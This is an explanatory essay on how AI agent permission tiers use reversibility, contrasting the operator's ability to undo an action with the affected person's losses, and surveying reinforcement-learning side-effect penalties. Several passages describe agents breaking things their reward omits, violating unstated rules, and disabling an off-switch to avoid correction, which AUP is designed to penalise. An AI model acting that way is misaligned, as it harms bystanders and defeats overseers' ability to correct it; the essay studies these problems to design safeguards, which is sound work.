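# Permission tiers for AI agents when the operator can undo an action but the affected person cannot

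## Permission tiers and whose ability to undo they measure

An AI agent is a system that uses tools to take actions, such as changing records, sending messages or making payments. An organisation that deploys one has to decide which actions the agent may take alone and which need a check first. It usually does this by sorting actions into permission tiers, with one rule for all the actions in a tier. The check is called a gate, and an action must pass it before taking effect. The familiar kind of gate is human approval, but a gate can also be a test of the evidence or a notice that gives somebody time to reply.

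Designers commonly sort actions into tiers by whether anyone can undo them. An agent can take easily undone actions without prior review because a person can correct mistakes afterwards, but someone should review harder-to-undo actions first. This test doesn't specify who undoes the action or whose situation has to return to what it was.

Suppose a bank runs an agent to watch for fraud. The agent mistakes a large incoming transfer for the proceeds of a scam and freezes the customer's account. The customer had just sold a car, and the transfer was the buyer's payment. The customer calls the bank twice and sends in the bill of sale, and three weeks later an employee reads the file and unfreezes the account. The bank is the operator, the institution that deploys the agent and controls the systems it acts on. The customer is the affected person, meaning someone who bears an action's effects,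 whether or not they use the agent or know of it. The freeze was a mistaken action, meaning one the bank would not have taken had it known the facts.

For the bank, the repair is complete, and it took an employee only a few minutes to change the account's status from frozen back to active. The freeze was reversible for the operator, meaning that the bank could return its own records and systems to their earlier state with acceptable effort and expense. But the customer spent three weeks without access to wages. A rent payment failed, the landlord charged a fee, and the customer spent several evenings waiting in phone queues and scanning documents. An action is reversible for the affected person only if they can get back to the position they would have been in without it, counting time, effort, money, chances and privacy. The bank can offer redress, which is whatever an institution does to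 put a mistake right, including correcting the record, back payment, compensation and an apology. Refunding the landlord's fee and apologizing would not give the customer those evenings back. The unrecovered loss is whatever the customer has still lost after the bank has undone the freeze and provided any redress.

A tier scheme that looks only at the database will file this freeze among the harmless actions.

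### How published schemes use reversibility

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority publishes the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, a guide for organisations that deploy agents. Version 1.5 (20 May 2026) treats risk as a function of how likely a failure is and how severe its impact would be. Severity depends on factors including the domain's tolerance for error, the agent's access to sensitive data and external systems, the scope of its actions, and whether its modifications to data and systems are "easily reversed". An agent that schedules meetings meets this last criterion because it can reschedule them after an error, but an agent that emails people outside the organisation does not.

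The freeze also passes under that wording. IMDA adds a qualification that could reach further. A modification may be hard to reverse if it triggers downstream obligations, such as when the agent enters into a contract or a sale. Restoring a database does not cancel a contract. But the operator is a party to the obligations in these examples, and the guide gives no example of an obligation between the affected person and somebody else, such as the customer's rent that fell due during the freeze. A careful operator could read the clause broadly enough to cover the rent, but the clause contains no instruction to do so.

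The meeting example also works only for some meetings. In its list of what can go wrong with agents, IMDA notes that wrong medical appointments may affect a patient's health. The same calendar edit corrects a team meeting or a hospital scan entered on the wrong day. But a patient who turns up for a scan that the agent has moved must wait weeks for the next free slot, even if the operator corrects the calendar.

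The advice on approvals also leans toward protecting the operator. IMDA lists permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments as examples of irreversible actions that need a human's consent, but it does not list withholding a payment. Requiring consent for payments protects the operator from losing money when an agent pays the wrong person. If an agent instead withholds money from the right person, the operator still has the money and can release it at any time, but the person waiting for it bears the loss.

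In addition to irreversible actions, the same passage lists high-stakes actions, such as final decisions in high-risk domains and actions that may trigger liability. A bank could include account freezes in that category. X0PA, a recruitment software company in the guide, keeps human checkpoints at shortlisting and final selection because it considers recruitment a high-impact domain. It has a checkpoint at shortlisting even though software can put a rejected applicant back on the list in a second.

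The guide's fullest working example of tiers comes from Dayos, a Singapore-based automation company that replaced its own IT helpdesk system with an agent. Before launch, Dayos sorted every type of ticket into three tiers by scoring how bad an error would be, whether the action can be undone, and whether a human could realistically review each step.

| Tier | Share of tickets | Reversibility | Typical tickets | What the agent may do |
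|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Full | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | Propose a fix and adjust it until the requester confirms; no engineer takes part |
| 2 | 30% | Partial | Chart-of-accounts updates, integration mapping corrections, failed connections between systems | Diagnose the fault and propose a fix; an engineer signs off before anything runs |
| 3 | 10% | Limited | Production deployments, security changes, permission modifications | Nothing |

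A reviewer audits a cross-section of Tier 1 tickets biweekly. According to the case study, this is enough because every Tier 1 action is reversible, so staff can correct errors without lasting damage. That is plausible for most tickets at Dayos, but the word "reversible" doesn't explain why. The employee who asks for a password reset is also the person who suffers if it goes wrong. That employee sees the proposed fix, can object immediately, and stands to lose perhaps an hour. By contrast, nobody proposed the freeze to the bank customer, who learned of it when a card failed and lost more each day it lasted. An operator that applied Tier 1 at a bank would lack the conditions that made it safe at Dayos.

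Even inside Dayos the fit is imperfect. If the agent wrongly grants an access request, someone may read a file, and they will still know what it said after the access is revoked. The percentages measure the share of helpdesk tickets the agent handles without an engineer, not who is harmed by its errors.

Some research schemes separate out effects that reach outsiders. Younesi (2026), in *Do I Need the Cloud?*, sorts tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent, such as one search, one file edit or one message) into four risk classes. R0 covers read-only calls. R1 covers reversible, low-impact changes, such as an unsent draft or a private calendar entry. R2 covers changes that are visible to outsiders or that affect money or privacy, and R3 covers changes that are destructive or hard to reverse. Rescheduling a meeting, which Singapore's guide uses as its model of easy reversal, is R2 when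 the attendees are notified, because the notice leads several people to rearrange their day. That puts it in the same class as an email to an outsider. Since the same tool can make both private changes and changes that notify others, Younesi classifies each call by its tool and arguments together.

The classes play a limited role in Younesi's system. A small local model proposes each action, and a gate decides whether to run it or pass the step to a larger model. Actions in R2 and R3 need more confidence to run locally. The larger model normally reviews the steps passed to it, although an operator's policy can require a human. The experiments do not show that the classes help. On 52 test tasks, with the share of escalated steps held equal, the gate reached 82.7 per cent success both with and without the risk information. Wrong actions in class R2 or above made up 3.8 per cent of steps with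 it and 5.8 per cent without it, a difference of one step. Younesi describes the classes as research annotations and claims no safety guarantee for them.

*SemaClaw* (2026), a design for a personal agent, has only two tiers. Tools that stay within the agent's own workspace run freely, and any tool that reaches beyond it needs the user's consent for each call by default. Both this rule and Younesi's R2 would apply to the account freeze. But they would also apply to nearly everything else an agent does at a bank, since most of it involves money and happens outside the agent's workspace, so they would not help the bank distinguish a freeze from a change of address.

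*POLAR* (2026) measures reversibility more finely. It searches backwards from a sequence of actions for later calls that would reverse it, and scores each link from 0 to 1. An exact inverse gets the full weight *w* of the annotation that records it. A reversal that works only within some bound scores *w* while the bound holds and 0 after that. A compensating action, which makes up for an earlier action without cancelling it, scores *w* × (1 − *l*), where *l* is the weight given to the kind of loss involved. External side effects score 0, as do actions that irreversibly consume something. The compensation formula can account for something like unrecovered loss, but an "unfreeze" call is a natural candidate for the exact inverse of a "freeze" call, and exact inverses get no deduction. The customer's three weeks would lower the score only if the annotators had entered them as a bound or a loss.

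Other sources don't specify who can undo an action. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) has a scale from "fully reversible" to "irreversible or cascading", which it describes as the ability to undo actions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) teaches a three-tier model in which low-risk, reversible actions run without a prompt, medium-risk actions trigger a notification and a short window to cancel, perhaps 30 seconds, and high-risk or irreversible actions wait for approval. The person who can cancel during that window is the agent's user. At the bank, that is an employee, who has no reason to cancel a freeze that looks correct.

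*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) is closer to the bank's own business. It grades twelve classes of action by how hard they are to undo and by their consequences. It classes moving funds as irreversible, but recommending how to dispose of a case, escalating it and setting its priority as "fully reversible". A manager can change a priority at will, but the change does not undo the delay for a customer whose complaint has already spent a month at the bottom of the queue.

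Time drops out explicitly in *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of how agents can change course in the middle of a task. It separates what the agent knows, which the agent can always roll back, from its changes to the outside world, which it can roll back only in part. Clock time spent during execution is a sunk cost and forms no part of the model, because it plays no role in the decision to roll back. For that decision the reasoning is sound: the minutes have gone whether the agent backs out or not. A permission tier answers an earlier question. Before the agent acts, no time is sunk yet, and the weeks that a customer may spend waiting are among the things the operator is choosing to risk. (Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which systems learn from reward, has formal measures of reversibility that can take account of how long the way back is.)

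### How often agents take irreversible actions

The largest published count comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (18 February 2026). It covers a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public API, the interface through which customers' software uses its Claude models. Privacy constraints kept the researchers from inspecting the data by hand, so they had Claude score each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, and judge from context whether a human or some other safeguard was present.

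Only 0.8 per cent of the sampled calls, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible. Some 80 per cent of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for approval, and 73 per cent appeared to have a human involved in some way. The figures for human involvement are upper bounds, because Anthropic's checks found that Claude was nearly always right when it classified a call as having no human involved, but sometimes labelled a call as involving a human when none was.

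The 0.8 per cent figure depends on the definition of "irreversible". The post gives one example, sending an email to a customer, and leaves the precise definitions to a separate appendix. The example suggests that an email counts as irreversible because the sender cannot recall it. An email with the wrong opening hours would then count as irreversible, even if a correction followed a minute later and the mistake did the customer almost no harm. A freeze that staff can lift would presumably fall among the other 99.2 per cent.

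Several features of the sample make the count even less informative about the affected person's situation. Anthropic had no reliable way to join separate API calls into sessions, so Claude judged each call by itself. Suppose the bank's agent flags a transfer, lowers the customer's trust rating and then freezes the account. Each of these three calls has an obvious inverse, but the harm comes from their combination and from how long they stay in effect. When the agent makes the third call, nobody looking at it can know whether an employee will lift the freeze in an hour or in three weeks.

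Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the calls. Sampling by call also gives extra weight to work done in many small steps, since a coding agent may edit files repeatedly in one task, while a freeze takes one call. The 0.8 per cent is therefore a share of agents' activity, not of deployments, and still less of the people whom agents affect. Those people are mostly missing from the context that Claude used to classify the calls. It included material such as the agent's instructions and the conversation so far, which would not show that a landlord charged someone a late fee the following month. Claude also could not tell real actions from tests, or see reviews that a customer's own staff carried out later. The unseen reviews could make the calls look riskier than they were, since some that looked unsupervised may have had a human behind them.

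Risk scores in the same study suggest that a count of irreversible actions can leave out risky ones. Claude gave an average risk score of 4.4 to groups of calls that retrieved and displayed patients' medical records, compared with 3.6 for deploying fixes to live web applications, even though retrieving a record changes nothing that the operator could undo. Anthropic calls its headline numbers reassuring but adds that averages can obscure the deployments where risk and autonomy are highest.

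### The case for tiering by the operator's undo

Measuring the operator's ability to undo an action still has real advantages over the alternatives, and the first is that the operator can test it. A bank can practise unfreezing a test account, but it can't test what a month without wages would do to a customer. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) reports controlled recovery experiments on files, a version-control system, a database and three web browsers. Recovery depended on factors such as whether the system had captured the earlier state and what had changed since. An engineer can check these in an afternoon without asking customers for anything.

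Reversibility is also easy to record and reuse. Waghmare and Sufi built a registry that assigns one of five reversibility classes to each of 536 tools, with rules that take account of a call's arguments. They then replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs. A guard using the classes put a gate before the responsible action in all 29 runs where an attack had succeeded and they could attribute it to a particular action. A cruder rule that only separated reading from writing did so in 18. Using the classes added nine approval points across 1,209 harmless runs. That is a good trade-off, although 29 attacks is a small sample.

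The labels are less settled than this suggests. When Waghmare and Sufi translated the tools' own annotations into their classes, the results differed from their draft labels for 118 of 481 tools. Of 148 ratings that a reviewer approved, only 75 matched the registry. An opponent of operator-side tiers might cite this disagreement, but it seems to me to help the other side too, because people who disagree this much about whether a file is recoverable are unlikely to agree more readily about whether a stranger can recover a lost month.

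Basing permission tiers on whether the operator can undo an action works unusually well for software, where agents first spread. Programmers routinely keep old versions of their code. More importantly, the developer whose agent breaks a file is usually the one who has to restore it, so the operator and the affected person are the same person or work in the same office. Asking whether the operator can undo an action is then nearly the same as asking whether the affected person can recover from it.

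Reviewers' attention is also limited. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) notes that users approve by reflex if prompted too often, while too few prompts let irreversible damage through. It proposes sorting actions by reversibility and impact, then denying some outright, allowing low-risk ones automatically and sending the rest to a human. *SemaClaw* justifies its two tiers on the grounds that requiring explicit approval for every tool call would make an agent unusable. IMDA likewise considers continuous human oversight of all agent workflows impractical at scale. It suggests that operators track how often reviewers overrule the agent and how quickly they respond, since a low override rate or a short response time may mean that reviewers are rubber-stamping. If a bank sent every action with any effect on a customer to a human, it would send almost everything,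 and a tired employee would reach the mistaken freeze in the middle of a long queue.

Requiring approval can also harm customers. If a fraud agent must wait for approval before it freezes an account, a real thief has more time to empty it. A hold that staff can lift later is a sensible way to act quickly on uncertain evidence. Anthropic makes a more general version of this argument about its own use of agents. As agents become able to do the work of a person or a team, the benefits lost by not deploying them grow, and the engineering problem becomes how to limit the damage any one agent can do. Being able to restore records is one such limit. It is often necessary for repairing the harm to the customer too, because a bank that has lost the account's history will struggle to do so.

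Anthropic supports its case against requiring human approval of every action with usage data from Claude Code, its coding agent. People with fewer than 50 sessions use full automatic approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, rising to more than 40 per cent by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for newcomers. Anthropic interprets these trends as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in. It concludes that rules requiring approval of every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and that regulators should ask whether humans can monitor and intervene effectively.

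The argument is persuasive about software but weaker elsewhere. This is partly because, as Anthropic's researchers note, code is unusually easy to supervise. People can test and review it before release, whereas checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take considerable effort. A programmer who watches Claude Code also sees the mistake happen and will bear its consequences. When the bank's agent freezes the wrong account, the employee's screen shows a successful fraud intervention, while the customer has the evidence that something has gone wrong. The bank can intervene only once the customer reaches someone who will listen.

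A check on the user's intentions would not help either. Anthropic describes an "auto mode" in which a second model examines each action before it runs. This is meant to stop dangerous actions that depart from what the user intended and let the rest proceed without a prompt. The mistaken freeze would pass this check because the bank intended its agent to freeze accounts that looked like this one.

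The objection to requiring approval for every action still holds, but it leaves room for a gate on a small class of actions, chosen by how much they harm people outside the organisation. (Getting reviewers to consider each request instead of approving it by reflex is a separate problem.) The operator's ability to undo an action remains a good guide to whether it needs approval when the operator is also the affected person, or when the effect ends as soon as the record is changed back. It is misleading when they are different people and the loss builds up before the action is undone. Comparing reversibility for the operator with reversibility for the affected person distinguishes these cases.

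| | Reversible for the person | Not reversible for the person |
|---|---|---|
| **Reversible for the operator** | The agent files a customer's enquiry under the wrong heading; an employee moves it a minute later, before it has delayed anything. | The agent freezes the wrong account; the bank unfreezes it three weeks later. |
| **Not reversible for the operator** | The agent pays a refund twice; the operator cannot recover the second payment and writes it off, and the customer has lost nothing. | The agent permanently deletes the only copy of the photographs that a customer sent in to support a claim. |

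A rule based on whether the operator can undo an action requires approval for both actions in the bottom row, including the double refund, which harms no customer. It lets the agent take both actions in the top row without approval. That is right for the misfiled enquiry but wrong for the freeze in the top-right cell, because the three weeks it lasts harm the customer even though the bank can undo it.

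## What reinforcement learning measures of reversibility capture

To distinguish the freeze from the misfiled enquiry, an operator has to measure how far an action moves a person from where they would otherwise have been, and how long it would take them to get back. Reinforcement learning has roughly similar measures, but researchers designed them to keep agents from breaking things, without considering effects on someone's wages. They capture only part of what the bank customer lost.

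In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error in an environment that its designers describe as a set of states. Each state is a full description of the situation at one moment, such as the position of every object in a room. After each action, the environment moves to a new state and the agent receives a number called the reward. The goal of training is to find the policy, or rule for choosing an action in each state, that yields the most reward over time. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward one step away is worth 0.99 times the same reward now, and one two steps away is worth 0.99², or about 0.98, times as much.

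A reinforcement learning agent has no incentive to avoid damaging things that its reward leaves out. Suppose it earns reward for crossing a room quickly, and a vase stands on the shortest path. If the reward doesn't depend on the vase, the best policy is to go straight through it, because a detour takes longer and breaking the vase doesn't reduce the reward. The designer could add penalties for breaking vases and lamps, but the agent might still harm something the designer hadn't listed, such as a cat.

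Language-model agents have the same problem. In *RLVP* (2026), agents learned system-administration and customer-service tasks with reward only for the outcome. They solved the tasks but broke rules that the reward left out, such as the requirement to read a record before changing it. Adding a penalty for violations brought them close to zero while success stayed high, but someone first had to write the rules down.

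### Relative reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wanted an agent that avoids needless damage without a list of things to protect. At every step their agent receives

task reward − β × *d*(*s*; *b*)

Here *s* is the current state, *b* is the baseline state, *d* measures how far *s* deviates from *b*, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The agent can still do something irreversible when the reward for the task outweighs the penalty. For example, it can break eggs to make an omelette because the omelette is worth more than the penalty for breaking them. It has no reason to walk through the vase, since the moment saved is worth less than the penalty.

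They build *d* from reachability, which combines how surely and how quickly the agent can get from one state to another:

*R*(*x*; *y*) = max E[γᴺ]

*N* is the number of steps from *x* to *y*, γ is the discount factor, E averages over chance, and the maximum runs over every policy the agent could follow. The agent's current state has reachability 1. With γ = 0.99, a state it can certainly reach in ten steps has reachability 0.90, and a state it can never reach again has reachability 0. If γ = 1, the number of steps no longer matters, and reachability is the chance of ever getting there.

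One could measure deviation as the difficulty of returning to the baseline, 1 − *R*(*s*; *b*). But a single irreversible act pushes this to its maximum. The agent then pays the same for one broken vase as for a hundred, and after the first it has no reason to spare the rest. Relative reachability solves this by looking at every state *x* in the environment, |*S*| of them in all:

*d*(*s*; *b*) = (1 ÷ |*S*|) × Σ max(*R*(*b*; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0)

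The relative measure calculates how much less reachable each state is now than it would have been from the baseline, counts any gain as zero, and averages the results. Each additional broken vase makes more states unreachable, which increases the penalty. In one test, a box blocks the agent's way to a goal. The quickest route pushes the box into a corner, where it can't be moved again, while a slightly longer route pushes it aside and leaves it movable. Agents with the relative measure took the longer route, while agents with the simple measure pushed the box into the corner, because either push made the original arrangement unrecoverable.

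The choice of baseline matters as much as the formula. Using the starting state as the baseline fails wherever things change without the agent. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this failure, which they call interference, with a conveyor belt that carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so an agent that compares the world with its starting state takes the dish off the belt before the customer can eat it.

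A penalty can compare the world with what it would have become if the agent had never acted. This baseline removes interference but creates another fault, called offsetting. In one example, a vase is moving towards the end of a conveyor belt, where it will break, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. The vase is broken in the baseline, so once the agent has collected its reward, it can lower its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt.

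Krakovna and colleagues prefer the stepwise inaction baseline, which is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing in place of its latest action only. The agent is then penalized once for each effect, when it causes it, and gains nothing by putting the vase back. But this comparison misses delayed damage. If an agent sets a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the broken vase is part of the baseline. They therefore run both states forward, with the agent doing nothing from then on, and compare reachability throughout both futures. With this correction, relative reachability avoided the failures involving the corner, the stolen sushi and the returned vase.

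### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace states with goals. They supply a set of auxiliary rewards, which serve only as yardsticks, and ask how much of each the agent could still earn. *Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) is the discounted total the agent could collect under auxiliary reward *i* if it took action *a* in state *s* and then did its best. The penalty for the action is

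Σ |*Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅)|

where ∅ means doing nothing. They divide this sum by a scaling term, usually the total the agent could earn after doing nothing, multiply it by a weight λ, and subtract it from the task reward. Breaking a vase lowers what the agent could earn under every auxiliary reward that pays for intact vases. Relative reachability is roughly the special case with one auxiliary reward for each state.

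Designers often get an agent's reward wrong and correct it later, and the method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), is meant to keep that correction useful. The correction is useless if the agent has already destroyed what the right task needs, but an agent that keeps its ability to pursue many goals will probably keep its ability to pursue the right one. AUP penalises gains in this ability as well as losses, because an agent that disables its off-switch increases the reward it could obtain and prevents its designers from correcting it.

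Turner and colleagues drew the auxiliary rewards at random and compared the methods in five small gridworlds, which are simulated floors divided into squares.

| Test | Side effect to avoid | No penalty | Relative reachability | AUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options | Pushing a crate into a corner for good | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Damage | Bumping into a person who is pacing | Fails | Passes | Passes |
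| Correction | Disabling the off-switch | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Offset | Rescuing a vase, then putting it back on the belt | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Interference | Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Passes | Passes | Passes |

In Turner and colleagues' tests, five random rewards were enough for good behaviour. Relative reachability failed two of the five tests because they used a version that penalised only losses and compared the world with one where the agent never acted. They expect it to pass all five with their own baseline and a penalty on gains as well.

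The Damage test most closely resembles a case where a customer is harmed. When the agent bumps into the person, the simulation removes the person from the grid, and the agent can no longer bring about any state that includes them. The agent is penalized for this loss of options, so the person gets the same protection as the crate for the same reason.

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a larger world based on Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules make patterns of cells grow, move and die. The agent earns reward for building or removing certain patterns, while a separate score that it never receives records how much it disturbs unrelated green ones. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP in this world with a single auxiliary reward. On four tasks, AUP reduced side effects to 28, 39, 63 and 75 per cent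 of their level under the same learning algorithm without the penalty. Task reward rose on two tasks, held steady on one and fell on one. When λ was high enough, the agent stopped moving.

### Adaptations for language-model agents

Neither measure carries over directly to an agent working in a bank's systems. Exact relative reachability requires a reachability value for every pair of states and a simulator for the baseline, and Krakovna and colleagues call it intractable in anything more complex than a gridworld. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) adds that researchers have mostly predicted the effects of tools when evaluating language-model agents, for example by emulating the tools, and less often while the agents are working.

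Recent systems still measure whether an action can be reversed, but they calculate it differently. *POLAR*, described in the account of published schemes, scores a sequence of actions by its least reversible step, so one irreversible step reduces the total to zero. Relative reachability uses an average, so many trivial losses can obscure a single grave one. In simulated customer service, POLAR blocked any change that scored below 0.80. Average task reward rose in eight of eighteen combinations of model and domain. Four of six models did better at airline bookings, by 0.11 to 0.18 points, but two strong models lost more than 0.2 points in retail. Task reward does not measure harm prevented, so these figures provide little evidence about whether customers were better off.

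Waghmare and Sufi classify a tool call by what the acting party can restore with its existing authority. They acknowledge that an action may consume time or affect people before anyone compensates them. Their standard for exact restoration also requires that no outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state. When a landlord's bank rejects a payment from a frozen account, it has arguably acted on the changed state, so a strict reader could conclude that the freeze does not meet this standard.

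*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) builds more directly on AUP. It keeps the form of AUP's penalty but replaces the reward the agent could obtain with scores from overseers, such as smaller models.

### Counting other people's prospects

Both of the original measures depend on what the agent itself can do. Reachability assumes that the agent follows its best policy, and an auxiliary value is what the agent could earn. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), on the idea that AI might care for people as a mother cares for a child, describes the futures that AUP protects as the agent's own options. This hardly matters for a robot in a room, because if the robot cannot mend a broken vase, usually nobody else can either.

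A state describes the whole environment, so it can include the customer's rent. If it did, a freeze would put "rent paid on time" out of the agent's reach too, and relative reachability would register that loss. It would still miss most of the delay, because reachability takes the maximum over policies and so measures how soon the operator's system *could* release the money. The bank could have unfrozen the account within minutes on any day of those three weeks, but the harm to the customer depended on how long it actually took.

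Several researchers have tried including other parties in the agent's objective. In *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019) have the agent imagine trading places with another agent and value that position using its own past experience. The agent then maximises a weighted average of this value and its own, with the weight on its own value called "selfishness". In a test with a robot and a cat that could each hurt the other, less selfish robots harmed the cat less, but they learned more slowly and survived less well, because harming the cat removed the only danger in the room. The method assumes that both parties find the same things good and bad. This is plausible for a fall from a height, but a fraud agent has no experience of paying rent to draw on when it imagines being the customer.

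Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, drop the swap and use estimates of what others can expect from the state the agent leaves behind. When the agent finishes, it receives

α₁ × own reward + γ × α₂ × Σ P(*V*) × *V*(*s*′)

Each *V* is a possible account of how good the final state *s*′ is for somebody else, P(*V*) is the probability that the account is right, and α₂ is a "caring coefficient". In a related test, two agents act at the same time and both need the only key to a factory. An agent with no concern for the other leaves with the key and scores −24, while the other scores −123. With a caring coefficient of just over 0.011, it returns the key, which lowers its own score by 1 point to −25 and raises the other agent's by 90 points to −33.

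The answer also depends on how the designer combines several people's prospects. In another test by Alamdari and colleagues, an agent decides where to leave a doll for the next players. If it maximises their average prospects, it puts the doll near most of them. If it maximises the prospects of whoever is worst off, it puts the doll where the farthest player has the shortest walk. If it counts only harm, it leaves the doll alone, because any move would make one player worse off. A bank that moves its appeals desk from branches to an app faces much the same choice. Alamdari and colleagues also explored counting which courses of action other people can still begin, which for a customer might include paying a bill on its due date. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (2024) sets out this version again.

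Another approach measures a person's influence, called empowerment in this literature, as the amount of information their actions carry about what happens later. Empowerment is high when different choices lead to different results. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to increase one user's empowerment and measured the effect on a bystander, compared with a reference assistant. The bystander lost influence in 27 to 96 per cent of randomly generated gridworlds, depending on the conditions. They argue that reachability measures can miss this loss, because a state may remain reachable even when the bystander's own actions no longer help to bring it about. The frozen account seems a fair example, because it could become active again at any time but the customer's calls and documents had little effect on when.

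Empowerment can also miss losses because, as Krakovna and colleagues point out, an agent could remove one reachable state and add another without changing the total. By that measure, a customer who lost a job offer and gained a choice of gift vouchers might be no worse off.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) comes closest to measuring the affected person's own ability to reverse what was done. For each person and each possible goal, it defines a capability, which is 1 if the person has already attained the goal and otherwise γ times the capability expected at the next step. This is the discounted probability that the person attains the goal, and the paper describes it as a hybrid of reachability and attainable utility. The calculation uses a model of how people behave, including their mistakes, and does not assume that anyone follows the best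 policy. A right of appeal that hardly anyone knows how to use would therefore add little to a person's capability.

One measure combines each person's capabilities into an amount of power in bits, where one bit means the person can choose between two goals and be sure of achieving either. It then combines these amounts across people, giving the most weight to those with the least power. At one setting of the formula, no gain to three people who start with one bit each can make up for taking a fourth person's only bit. With an average over all customers instead, small savings for thousands of them could cancel out one missed rent payment.

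An agent with this objective would sometimes ask for confirmation before doing something irreversible. In their example, the person who confirms also lives with the result. Asking a bank employee to confirm a freeze does much less for the customer, because the employee doesn't live with the result. The work is still theoretical. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) derives algorithms for computing the metric from a model of the world, but the 2026 paper still calls for an assessment with real people.

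Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, trained a coding assistant to complete the predictable parts of a program and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make. In a study with 18 participants, people preferred it to a strong alternative 78 per cent of the time. It empowers only its user. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) also considers outsiders, in a setting where agents' favours to one another can damage the work of an absent team. A penalty on harmful favours cut the rate of harm among the riskiest requests from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent. It also cut the share of favours that agents granted from 77.5 to 70.5 per cent, so some of the reduction in harm came from helping less.

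### A payment that arrives 45 days late

Suppose an agent at a benefits office mistakenly suspends a payment due today, and the discount factor is 0.99 a day. If the agent had left the payment alone, the record would be active, the person would have the money, and the rent would be paid on time, so each of these states has a baseline reachability of 1.

The operator can restore the record in one day, so its reachability falls to 0.99, a loss of 0.01. The person has to prove their entitlement and wait for a reviewer, and the money arrives after 45 days. The reachability of the payment is therefore 0.99⁴⁵, or about 0.64, a loss of about 0.36. The rent fell due during the wait, so the reachability of paying it on time is 0, a loss of 1.

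| State | Who has to reach it | Time needed | Loss at 0.99 a day | Loss without discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record active | Operator | 1 day | 0.01 | 0 |
| Money received | Person | 45 days | 0.36 | 0 |
| Rent paid on time | Person | Never | 1 | 1 |

Without discounting, reachability ignores delay. It is 1 whether the person gets the money after one day, 45 days or ten years. Engineers have reason to like the undiscounted version, which penalises only irreversible changes and avoided offsetting in the vase test. But it would treat every late payment as harmless unless the person lost something else in the meantime.

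None of these papers makes this calculation. Krakovna and colleagues introduced discounted reachability and the comparison with a baseline. Heitzig and Potham measure what a person can reach, and their capability measure would be 0.64 for the money and 0 for the rent. The calculation here extends their work by subtracting a person's capability from a baseline and comparing the result with the operator's loss to help choose a permission tier. This extension is an inference that nobody has yet tested on real suspensions.

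### Limits of the calculation

The figure of 0.36 depends heavily on the discount factor. At 0.999 a day the same wait produces a loss of 0.04, and at 0.95 it produces 0.90. The mathematics can't determine which factor is right. Discounting also means that each further day adds slightly less to the loss than the day before. For someone living on savings, the last week may be far worse than the first, and only evidence about how delay affects people can settle that.

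The choice of states matters even more. The average loss over the three states in the table is 0.46. Adding 97 other database entries that the suspension leaves unchanged lowers the average to 0.014, little more than the loss assigned to restoring the record. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting states by how much people value them, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback. Using the largest loss instead of the average would prevent this dilution, but every action makes something permanently unreachable, even if it is as minor as a free Tuesday evening. The largest loss is therefore useful only if somebody first draws up a short list of the things that matter.

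Even a well-chosen list doesn't settle what may outweigh the loss. If a scheme only subtracts a penalty for harm, a large enough benefit to the operator can outweigh any harm to the person. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* instead proposes first setting a limit on harm to the recipient, then choosing only among actions within that limit. A permission gate that applies no matter how much the operator would save follows the same logic.

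Doing nothing is a reasonable baseline for an agent that suspends payments, because the money goes out unless the agent acts. For an agent that issues payments, doing nothing means that nobody gets paid, so wrongly withholding a payment counts as no loss. Krakovna and colleagues describe a similar problem with a car on a winding road, where doing nothing leads to a crash, so the agent is not penalized for spilling coffee inside the car. A fairer baseline for either agent would be the amount the person was due, paid on the day it was due. The operator may not know that amount when the agent acts, because the person's entitlement is what is in doubt.

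In ordinary administration, offsetting takes the form of a belief that restoring an old record puts everything right. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests on files, restoring a saved copy brought back the original text but erased what a later writer had added. Similarly, a benefits office that rolled a claimant's record back to the day before the suspension could delete a change of address the claimant had filed while waiting.

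The stepwise baseline also handles repairs badly. The day after a mistaken suspension, it compares the agent's action with doing nothing that day, so the agent incurs no penalty for leaving the suspension in place. AUP would penalise lifting the suspension if that changed how much reward the agent could obtain, because it counts gains as well as losses. Relative reachability counts gains as zero, so it neither penalises nor rewards the repair. Neither penalty gives the agent a reason to correct its own mistake, so the operator has to supply one separately.

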